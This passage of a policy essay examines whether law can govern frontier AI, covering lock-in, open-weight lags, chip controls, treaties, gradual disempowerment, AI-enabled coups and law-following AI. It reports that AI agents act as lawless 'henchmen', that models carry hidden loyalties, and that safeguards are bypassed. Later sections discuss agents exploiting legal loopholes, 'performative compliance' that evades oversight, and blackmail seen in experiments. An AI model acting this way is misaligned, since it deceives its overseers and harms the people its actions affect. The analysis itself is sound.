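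**Constitutional entrenchment.** Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Prohibition, the amendment banning alcohol, was still repealed by another amendment in December 1933. It had taken effect in January 1920, with about 1,500 federal agents to enforce it nationwide. A constitutional rule on AI could be equally unenforceable, and it would be much harder to correct than a statute. Entrenchment makes more sense for simple principles that don't depend on the technology, such as a right to appeal to a human judge.

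### Control that lasts too long

Control over AI might not last, but if it did, it could preserve mistaken values. People have often been confident about moral views that their descendants found appalling, and some wrote those views into law. Until 1808, the US Constitution prohibited any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people can, could make such mistakes last far longer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

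- Institutions change partly because the people in them die, forget, disagree or reinterpret their goals.
- AI systems could store a detailed statement of values without errors, and compare copies of themselves to detect any change.
- An institution run by such systems could pursue the same values indefinitely if nobody had the power to overthrow it.
- If it controlled enough of the world's economy and weapons, nobody would.

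They conclude that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years. In the survival model, a 50% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million. The risk for national constitutions is roughly 50,000 times higher. The argument therefore depends on AI removing nearly every known historical cause of institutional failure.

That makes it a weak objection to laws like SB 53. Even a law with a 1% chance of disappearing each year has only a 37% chance of surviving for a century, and no AI systems have been assigned to defend SB 53. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also claim only that lasting control would be feasible. It would require AI that reliably pursues chosen goals, which developers can't yet build.

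Leaving AI unregulated could also lock in one group's values, since a company or government with the most capable systems could try to impose its own. A law that kept it accountable would make that harder, so people who worry about lock-in have a reason to support some controls on AI, including limits on how governments may use it.

Legislators could also try to preserve people's ability to change their minds rather than any particular set of values. They could require that human institutions be able to amend the instructions of any AI system that governs or enforces the law, and that no such system be able to block an election or a repeal. This would reduce the danger but not avoid the choice entirely. A rule that protects future voters still has to define who may vote, and a later majority may be able to repeal it.

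The objection is most serious for a law that used highly capable AI to enforce itself permanently. Such a law might survive budget cuts, hostile courts and careless successors, but the people living under it would lose the ordinary ways of getting rid of a bad law.

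## Developers, countries and military uses outside the law's reach

Even a long-lasting law might do little about AI if the most dangerous models came from people it did not cover. Legislatures have authority over companies that operate or sell in their territory, but much less over foreign developers and anyone who has already downloaded a model. They also often exempt their countries' armed forces.

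### Moving to weaker rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, although most of the owners live elsewhere. A developer could similarly train its models in a country with no frontier AI law. It might not have to move its staff, because engineers can operate a distant data centre over the internet.

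Many politicians conclude that a country must drop its safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on companies' competitiveness. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but AI rules could have larger effects because a training run is much easier to move abroad than a steelworks.

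The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a large market can instead set rules for companies everywhere. She calls this the Brussels effect, after the EU's regulators, and thinks it needs five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies don't want to lose it.
- Its government has the expertise and the will to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily leave, such as sales to local consumers.
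- Companies find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for that market.

Apple's responses to two EU laws show why the last condition matters. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide. When the EU made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, the company at first allowed them only there, because it can easily vary software by country.

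Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year in profit from the EU. Testing its model to the EU's standard costs €50 million, and training a separate model for Europe would cost €200 million. The cheapest way to stay in the market is to test the one model it sells everywhere, so customers in Brazil benefit too. But if a rule only requires switching off a feature, the developer can do that for European users at almost no cost and change nothing elsewhere. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about how developers train and test models, and weakest for rules about features and release dates.

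The size of the European market seems to matter to AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's Code of Practice. The EU's willingness to enforce its rules is less certain, because the Trump administration has pressed allies to loosen their rules, as Abiri describes. The Brussels effect also doesn't influence developers that don't want European customers, such as a laboratory that works only for an army.

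### Models that anyone can download

A legislature can forbid companies in its territory to publish a model's weights, but the best open-weight (downloadable) models come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail the best closed models, which companies sell without publishing the weights. He took each open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks, then found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

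The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. An average is therefore more informative than the lag on any one day, and Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, so the private results are probably a better guide to what the models can do, although that comparison is older.

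The gap is also wider for hacking. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lagged by six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a June model from Anthropic on three new simulated networks, which suggests a lag of about five months.

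Those months are valuable to defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals could download anything similar. GLM-5.3 then arrived with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. Even if that biased the results, anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

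### Open-weight models and the proposed wait

Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their own research. A lag of 93 days is only three days longer than the maximum wait. Kimi's actual lag was shorter, since Moonshot published its weights 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model Kimi equalled. If a 90-day wait had begun on the day of Fable 5.1's release, anyone who downloaded Kimi could have used an equally strong model for AI research 26 days before Anthropic could use Fable 5.1.

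But the wait would begin when a developer finished training a model, normally before releasing it to the public. The table assumes different intervals between the end of training and release, and in every case another 64 days before an equally good open-weight model appears.

| Days from end of training to release | Open-weight equivalent appears on day | Developer's head start after a 60-day wait | Developer's head start after a 90-day wait |
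|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 days | None (26 days behind) |
| 30 | 94 | 34 days | 4 days |
| 60 | 124 | 64 days | 34 days |

Outsiders rarely know the first number. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lead longer. But Chinese laboratories also hold models back. Moonshot, for example, was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights.

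Even a developer with no head start might still keep its lead. It could keep using its previous model, and it may have far more computing power for experiments than anyone using the open-weight one. Slowing the leaders may also slow the companies behind them, because those that copy the leaders' models would have to wait longer for new ones to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

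The figures therefore suggest that if one country extended the wait to a year, others would catch up unless it also slowed them down. They don't show that a 60-day or 90-day wait would give China the lead.

Governments have few good ways to control open-weight models from abroad. They could stop companies from hosting a dangerous one, but a criminal can run a private copy. A general ban would also take useful tools from law-abiding people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A narrower law could require American developers to test their most capable models before publishing the weights, but only China's government could impose the same duty on Moonshot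 or Zhipu.

### Armies and intelligence agencies

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to a hospital and an army, the Act still applies to the hospital's use. Governments have a legitimate reason for such exemptions, because publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. The EU's treaties also leave national security to its member countries.

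The Constitution prevents American states from regulating how federal agencies operate, including how the Defense Department uses AI. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department wrote the directive itself and can change it without asking Congress.

Contracts sometimes impose stricter limits, but these restrain a government only until another supplier offers terms it prefers. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits in February 2026, the department moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, and OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department.

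Congress could turn such limits into law, preferably before the armed forces depend on the uses it wants to prevent. But secrecy makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because legislators may not learn about a harmful use even after it has become common. They also need the cooperation of the officials they are trying to restrain, and those officials can say that a rival country is ignoring the same limits and that the proof is classified.

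American surveillance law shows how a government can secretly violate a legal limit and how a legislature can later change the law to fit the practice. A 1978 act anticipated the risk of unchecked surveillance and required court orders for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without court orders. The public learned of this more than four years later, when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005. In 2008 Congress authorised much of this kind of surveillance and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

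Congress can also refuse to fund a project. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but intelligence agencies continued parts of the work under other names. A spending ban on a kind of AI would probably have to describe the forbidden activity, such as tracking Americans without a warrant, rather than name a programme.

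Legislators can write some useful rules without predicting the technology. They could require a named person to approve any use of nuclear weapons, whatever software advises that person. They could also require agencies to keep records that an inspector with a security clearance can examine. These rules wouldn't guarantee obedience, but they would give officials who object to an abuse something clear to cite.

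### Chip export controls

A country can influence foreign developers by restricting the chips they need. The American export rule of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. For China, the company made the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It similarly modified its next chip, the H100, and sold it as the H800.

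American export controls at first restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and data exchange. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under the data exchange limit, which mattered less for training, so the chips kept most of their value for that purpose. DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train the base model that surprised American investors. In October 2023 officials dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on measures of computing performance, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed much more slowly but had enough fast memory to run finished models well. The government has since loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

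Smugglers also weaken the controls. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also avoid the controls without smuggling, by renting chips in other countries.

It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China, but a simple model helps. If a country has 1/k of the leader's computing power, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the country reaches the leader's present capability after

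log k / log g years.

A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would lag by about 15 months if g is 3 and about 7 months if g is 10. The observed lag of roughly three to seven months is at or below the bottom of this range. Chinese developers may therefore have more than a quarter of the leader's computing power, or may make up for the shortage by copying, smuggling, renting and good engineering.

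Measuring the lag also leaves out part of the controls' effect, because a country with few chips might train one excellent model but be unable to run a million copies of it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls probably do slow Chinese developers, but there is little sign that they can create a lead of several years.

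In September Amodei asked the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he now supports: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The last would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds.

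China's government considers such controls hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological dominance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing AI while trying to slow China down and widen America's lead. These aims are in tension, but the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with it. America could offer to relax the chip controls in return for limits on AI that it could verify.

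### Agreements between countries

A treaty on frontier AI would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons, because training needs large data centres. Inspectors would still have to do several difficult things:

- They would need an inventory of advanced chips, including those already sold.
- They would have to find undeclared data centres, for example from satellite images and electricity use.
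- They would have to check what the chips were computing without learning commercial or military secrets. One proposal is to save samples of a training run and later repeat small parts of it, to see whether the developer described it honestly.
- Governments would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation.

Smuggled chips would complicate the inventory from the start. If someone gathered 140,000 of them in one place, and each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they could perform about 4.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than four times California's threshold for a frontier model. The actual chips are probably scattered among many owners, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

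The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same speed as above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. Better methods would let people do more with each operation, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction would be much harder to verify, because researchers can come up with better methods without using a data centre.

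Governments have so far agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

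The hotline is probably the more useful result because it could help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Each government can also see whether the other answers, but it can't check whether a human really made a decision inside the other's command centre.

Other countries want to go further. At the UN in September, Canada and 19 others called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm elections have made American agreement more likely.

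Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the board would evaluate AI models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. As of 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still urging other governments to set it up quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

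An international AI board could work like the Financial Stability Board, which publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. The Financial Stability Board can't give orders to banks, but national regulators make the listed banks hold more capital. An AI board could similarly identify dangerous models, but its findings could block a release only if national laws gave them force. Both the United States and China are members of the Financial Stability Board, and having both would be very valuable for AI.

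### Whether domestic law can be enough

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support most of the safeguards in Amodei's proposed law, including the government's power to block dangerous models. But they also want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause.

Their main disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build highly capable AI safely. Let N be the extra years that safety research needs, and L the number of years by which American developers lead those beyond the reach of American law. Domestic law can provide enough time only if

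N ≤ L.

Lifland thinks N is many years, far longer than America's lead, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". In his September essay, he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

But a year or two is also longer than the public estimates of the lead. If those estimates are roughly right, Amodei's own plan needs either a longer lead or some cooperation from China. He proposes chip controls to extend the lead and talks with China to gain cooperation, although he says little about the talks in the November essay. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That argument is convincing for a wait of two or three months, but much less so for two years.

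MIRI holds that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, and that building one anywhere would probably kill everyone. If so, the length of the lead is almost irrelevant, because a careful American developer gains nothing by stopping in time if a less careful one elsewhere continues. A milder form of this problem remains even if Amodei is right about N, because making American models safe doesn't make other countries' models safe.

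If a pause lasted longer than America's lead, authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, as Amodei fears. Lifland hopes that stopping would show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and try to slow China in other ways. This plan limits the danger, but the United States would have to judge China's intentions correctly while its lead was shrinking.

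Nobody has a reliable estimate of N. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July is evidence that current methods aren't good enough, but it doesn't show whether better ones are two years away or twenty. People who believe N is large still have reason to support domestic law, because a treaty would depend on it. The United States can't credibly promise China a limit on training if no American official has the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

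## Whether law still works on highly capable AI

An official's order to stop training a model has little effect unless the people running the data centre obey. Law relies on punishment deterring people and companies, officials understanding enough to act, and the state needing its citizens' cooperation. Some researchers argue that highly capable AI could weaken all three conditions.

### Punishing an AI agent

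*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts two accounts of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys only to avoid punishment. H.L.A. Hart argued that people in a working legal system also treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, so they follow it even when nobody is watching.

Punishment works on Holmes's bad man because he wants to keep his money and his freedom. Kolt sees several difficulties in punishing an AI agent. Developers and users may not want to build agents that a court can fine or shut down. If an agent is more capable than the people trying to disable it, they may fail. And an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that the threat of punishment has no effect.

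If a court can deter an AI system's owner, it doesn't need to deter the software. Courts can't imprison a corporation, but they make employers pay for many of their employees' wrongs, and legislators could extend that rule to AI agents. This approach works well for most commercial uses.

The threat of punishment deters an AI's user less when the user expects to escape it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that benefits the user. A henchman would not testify against its user in return for a lighter sentence. The user could also erase its memory, or leave it to commit crimes unsupervised and then deny knowing about them. If a fraud earns $1 million and the penalty is $5 million, a 30% chance of punishment makes the fraud unprofitable on average, but it becomes profitable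 if a henchman cuts that chance to 10%.

Owners are hardest to deter when they work for the government. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits over unlawful acts.

### AI that writes and enforces the rules

Officials already use AI to write law. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a law about stolen water meters, and told his colleagues only after they had passed it. Kolt adds that the United Arab Emirates has said it will use AI to draft national legislation, that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations, and that some American judges use it to research and draft opinions.

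People still vote on these texts or sign them. A short law about water meters is easy to check, so the council in Porto Alegre probably lost little by not knowing who wrote it. Approval would mean much less for a thousand-page statute that nobody could review without asking another AI system to summarise it.

Kolt also expects most of these tools to run on a handful of models, which could produce a "legal monoculture". Legislatures, agencies and courts normally catch some of one another's mistakes. If each independently had a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw in a law, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. If all three relied on one model with a 10% chance of missing the flaw, they could all miss it 10% of the time. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring courts and legislatures to use models from different developers, though developers often train on similar data.

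An AI system could also help write the rules that bind it. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, which describes how the company wants them to behave, credits several Claude models as contributors, though company employees made the final decisions. A lawmaker who relied on AI to draft a law on AI agents would have to notice if the draft was lenient toward them.

A different problem is that AI could make enforcement too effective. Legislators set many penalties knowing that most offenders escape. If police catch 2% of speeding drivers and fine them $200, speeding costs $4 on average. If cameras and AI agents caught everyone, the average cost would rise 50-fold, to $200. Legislators could lower the fine, but they would have to do the same for thousands of other offences.

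Kolt worries more that perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience and could punish people before they could challenge an unjust law in court. It would also give great power to whoever controlled the agents, since a government could enforce every minor rule against its critics and overlook its friends' offences. Officials already do this, but they need many people to help them. So the AI-assisted supervision that would help a small regulator check a few large companies could be dangerous if a government used it on the whole population.

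### Gradual disempowerment

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup, a rebellious AI or a single broken law. The part of their argument that concerns the state runs roughly as follows:

- States respond to their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials.
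- AI will become cheaper and better than people at most of this.
- Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI.
- A state that no longer needs its people will have less reason to respond to them.
- People will lose economic and cultural influence at the same time, so they will find it hard to reverse the change.

The last step depends on influence in one area supporting influence in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and shape public opinion, and the resulting policies can make them richer still. If most workers had lost their jobs, they could no longer strike, and they would have less money to spend on politics.

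Taxes offer some support for the premise that states respond to people because they need them. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from people's work rather than their investments. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves largely from oil, tax their citizens lightly and have no elected government. Researchers dispute how far oil is the cause. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969 and has stayed thoroughly democratic since, which suggests that such institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

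Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet American politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. They vote in large numbers and have organisations to defend them. But they also have working children, and neighbours who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect a whole population that the economy no longer needed.

**Whether AI will replace people.** Software can't do everything a state needs. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home, a rough guide to how many an AI agent could do with only a computer. If AI took all of those jobs and nobody found new ones, the government would still depend on the other 63% of workers, including most soldiers, nurses and builders. Replacing them would require capable robots, which have developed more slowly than software. So the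 second premise is more likely to come true in stages than all at once, and people would keep much of their bargaining power in the early ones.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disputes the idea that people would lose their influence. He argues that they would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. People would also keep their formal positions in the state, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control.

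Davidson thinks the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would probably cooperate rather than keep competing until they all lost power. His rough guess is that everyone losing power, even with AI that reliably does what people want, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose control. It is much less reassuring for an ordinary voter, because Davidson accepts that a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up with the power. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income today, and the richest 1% of people own 40% of its capital. If AI replaced all labour and nothing else changed, the richest 1% would receive 40% of all income. They could then spend far more on politics than everyone else, even if nobody lost the right to vote.

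**Whether people would resist.** In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for leaving out conflict. Their scenario contains many feedback loops that make disempowerment worse, but none that slow it. In practice, people who expect to lose their jobs join unions, protest and vote. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail.

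Lost jobs were a prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026, which supports this. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right about the later stages, people should use their influence early, for example to win part-ownership of AI companies or a guaranteed share of the taxes on them. Davidson draws the opposite lesson, that gradual problems can wait because people will understand them better as they appear. Waiting makes sense for choosing a policy's details, but it is risky if the people who need the policy are losing the power to demand it.

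Votes, property and courts give people a lot of protection, but they are legal rights, so they depend on someone carrying out court orders and counting votes honestly.

### Seizing power with AI

Taking over a country illegally has always required many helpers. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but within about three hours lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the quick vote was possible thanks to protesters and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

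Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report, "AI-Enabled Coups", that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later adopts.
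- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance rises to about 86%. Real refusals are not independent, because one officer's refusal may encourage others, so the loss of protection could be larger than in this example.

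A coup with AI would still be difficult. Software can't occupy a parliament without robots or willing soldiers, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. Several companies have models of similar ability, so a government or a rival could use one model to counter another. A hidden loyalty in a model would have to go undetected in testing, and an employee might reveal it. These obstacles are substantial today, but most would shrink if armies bought autonomous weapons in large numbers or one developer gained a long lead.

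Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup is already illegal everywhere, so banning it again would achieve little. South Korea's law worked partly because the people carrying out the orders had doubts about them. One proposal is to design AI agents to refuse such orders.

### Building AI that obeys the law

O'Keefe and colleagues call this proposal law-following AI. An agent would be loyal to its user within the law, and would refuse unlawful instructions even if that cost the user money. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. Modern AI models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so an agent could look up the relevant law, apply it to the task and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

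Under this scheme, an AI agent would have legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), which is otherwise critical of the idea, shows that the law already allows something similar. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but they hold their own assets, pay fines and need a regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could likewise have a dedicated fund that courts could use to compensate its victims.

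O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey constitutional law, the main criminal laws and basic duties not to injure others. They don't expect perfect obedience to every law, and they consider the case for obedience strongest for agents that exercise government power.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader research field called legal alignment. Besides making AI systems comply with legal rules, researchers could teach them how judges interpret unclear rules, and could use legal ideas such as an agent's duty of loyalty to design more trustworthy systems. Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide than a company's own list of values because elected legislatures make it in public.

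When a legislature amends a statute, an AI agent that consults the current text can change its conduct the same day, without retraining. This could reduce policy drift for conduct rules, but it wouldn't update a compute threshold that legislators hadn't changed.

A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's 2022 post introducing the idea, objected that an AI that follows people's preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But people's preferences conflict. A fraudster's agent could follow its user's preferences perfectly by stealing from someone else, and the law against theft settles whose preference should prevail.

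### An unlawful order

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who is losing an election. The president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents find the candidate's travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, leaving clues that point to foreign hackers.

Punishment might not deter this president. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can't be prosecuted for using their core constitutional powers, and some dissenting justices warned that this could protect a president who ordered an assassination. Lawyers dispute that reading, but a desperate president might rely on it.

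If a president ordered a law-following AI agent to kill a candidate, the agent would check whether the order was lawful before acting. The killing would be murder under military law, and the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians. The president's immunity from prosecution would not make the order lawful, so the agent would refuse, as a soldier should. The agent would also need a safe way to report the order to someone outside the chain of command, because otherwise the president could give the same order to another team.

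The order would be harder to recognise if the president divided it among several agents. One might look for security flaws in a model of bus, supposedly to fix them. Another might collect the candidate's schedule, supposedly for his protection. A third might be told that terrorists had hijacked a bus and be ordered to stop it immediately. The candidate would die even if each agent followed the law as it understood the facts. Human conspirators can deceive honest officials in the same way, but officials talk to one another and may become suspicious. Agents would need a way to compare tasks, which could itself be used for surveillance.

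A president could also ask government lawyers to declare the act lawful. In an August 2002 opinion, US Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use methods such as waterboarding. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004. An agent that always deferred to the department would have helped the interrogators, while one that relied on its own reading of the law would sometimes overrule officials who were right. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should act when the law is uncertain. For grave and irreversible acts, having the agent wait for a court ruling seems reasonable.

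### A lawful loophole

The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, along with the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find loopholes, some of which nobody would ever notice.

Suppose a law requires expensive filters at any plant that emits more than 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A company wants to build a plant that would emit 900 tonnes, and the filters would cost $40 million. Its AI agent instead sets up ten companies, each owning a tenth of the plant and emitting 90 tonnes, for $2 million in fees. The company saves $38 million, and the plant still emits 900 tonnes. Because every step is legal, an agent that follows the law has no legal grounds to refuse.

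The legislature could then amend the law to add together the emissions of plants under common control. Every law-following agent would stop using the trick as soon as the amendment took effect, which is better than waiting for inspectors to visit each plant. But if the amendment took a year and the agent could find another loophole in an afternoon, the company would keep avoiding the law's limits.

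An agent that follows only the letter of the law will exploit its wording, as Goodhart's law would predict. An agent could instead follow the law's purpose, but Hernandez Delgado argues that this gives up the main attraction of law-following AI. The agent would have to judge what the law is for, which requires the kind of moral and social reasoning that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

The second half of this criticism goes a little too far. Judges interpret statutes by their purpose without deciding every question of right and wrong, because they can consult the text, the legislature's debates and earlier cases. American tax law also has a general rule that a scheme must change the taxpayer's economic position in some meaningful way apart from the tax it saves. An agent that applied a similar rule to pollution would probably reject the ten companies. Like human judges, it would have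 more trouble with a scheme that had some genuine business purpose.

Other harms can arise without a loophole. Kolt warns that billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together do serious damage. Gradual disempowerment would also look lawful at each step, since a company can legally replace its staff with AI and a government can legally automate an office. Law-following agents would help cause both harms unless legislators had already passed laws to prevent them.

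Laws can also be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help recapture people who had escaped from slavery. Many refused, but an agent that carried out every legal duty would have helped. Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal alignment a "lower bound" to be combined with other safeguards, and say it can't replace regulation of the companies that build AI. A developer could design an agent that refuses unlawful acts and can also decline some lawful ones.

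### Alignment methods and the laws that require them

A law requiring AI agents to obey the law would achieve little unless developers knew how to build agents that obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents won't follow the law by default. According to Kolt, researchers have begun to test whether agents commit offences such as insider trading and deceptive marketing, and telling an agent to comply sometimes improves the results.

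Hernandez Delgado expects "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens. Models can already recognise some tests, and in experiments she cites, some models resorted to blackmail without being told to. She recommends better tests of legal compliance, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and continued monitoring after release. She also points out that nobody can yet guarantee compliance in advance.

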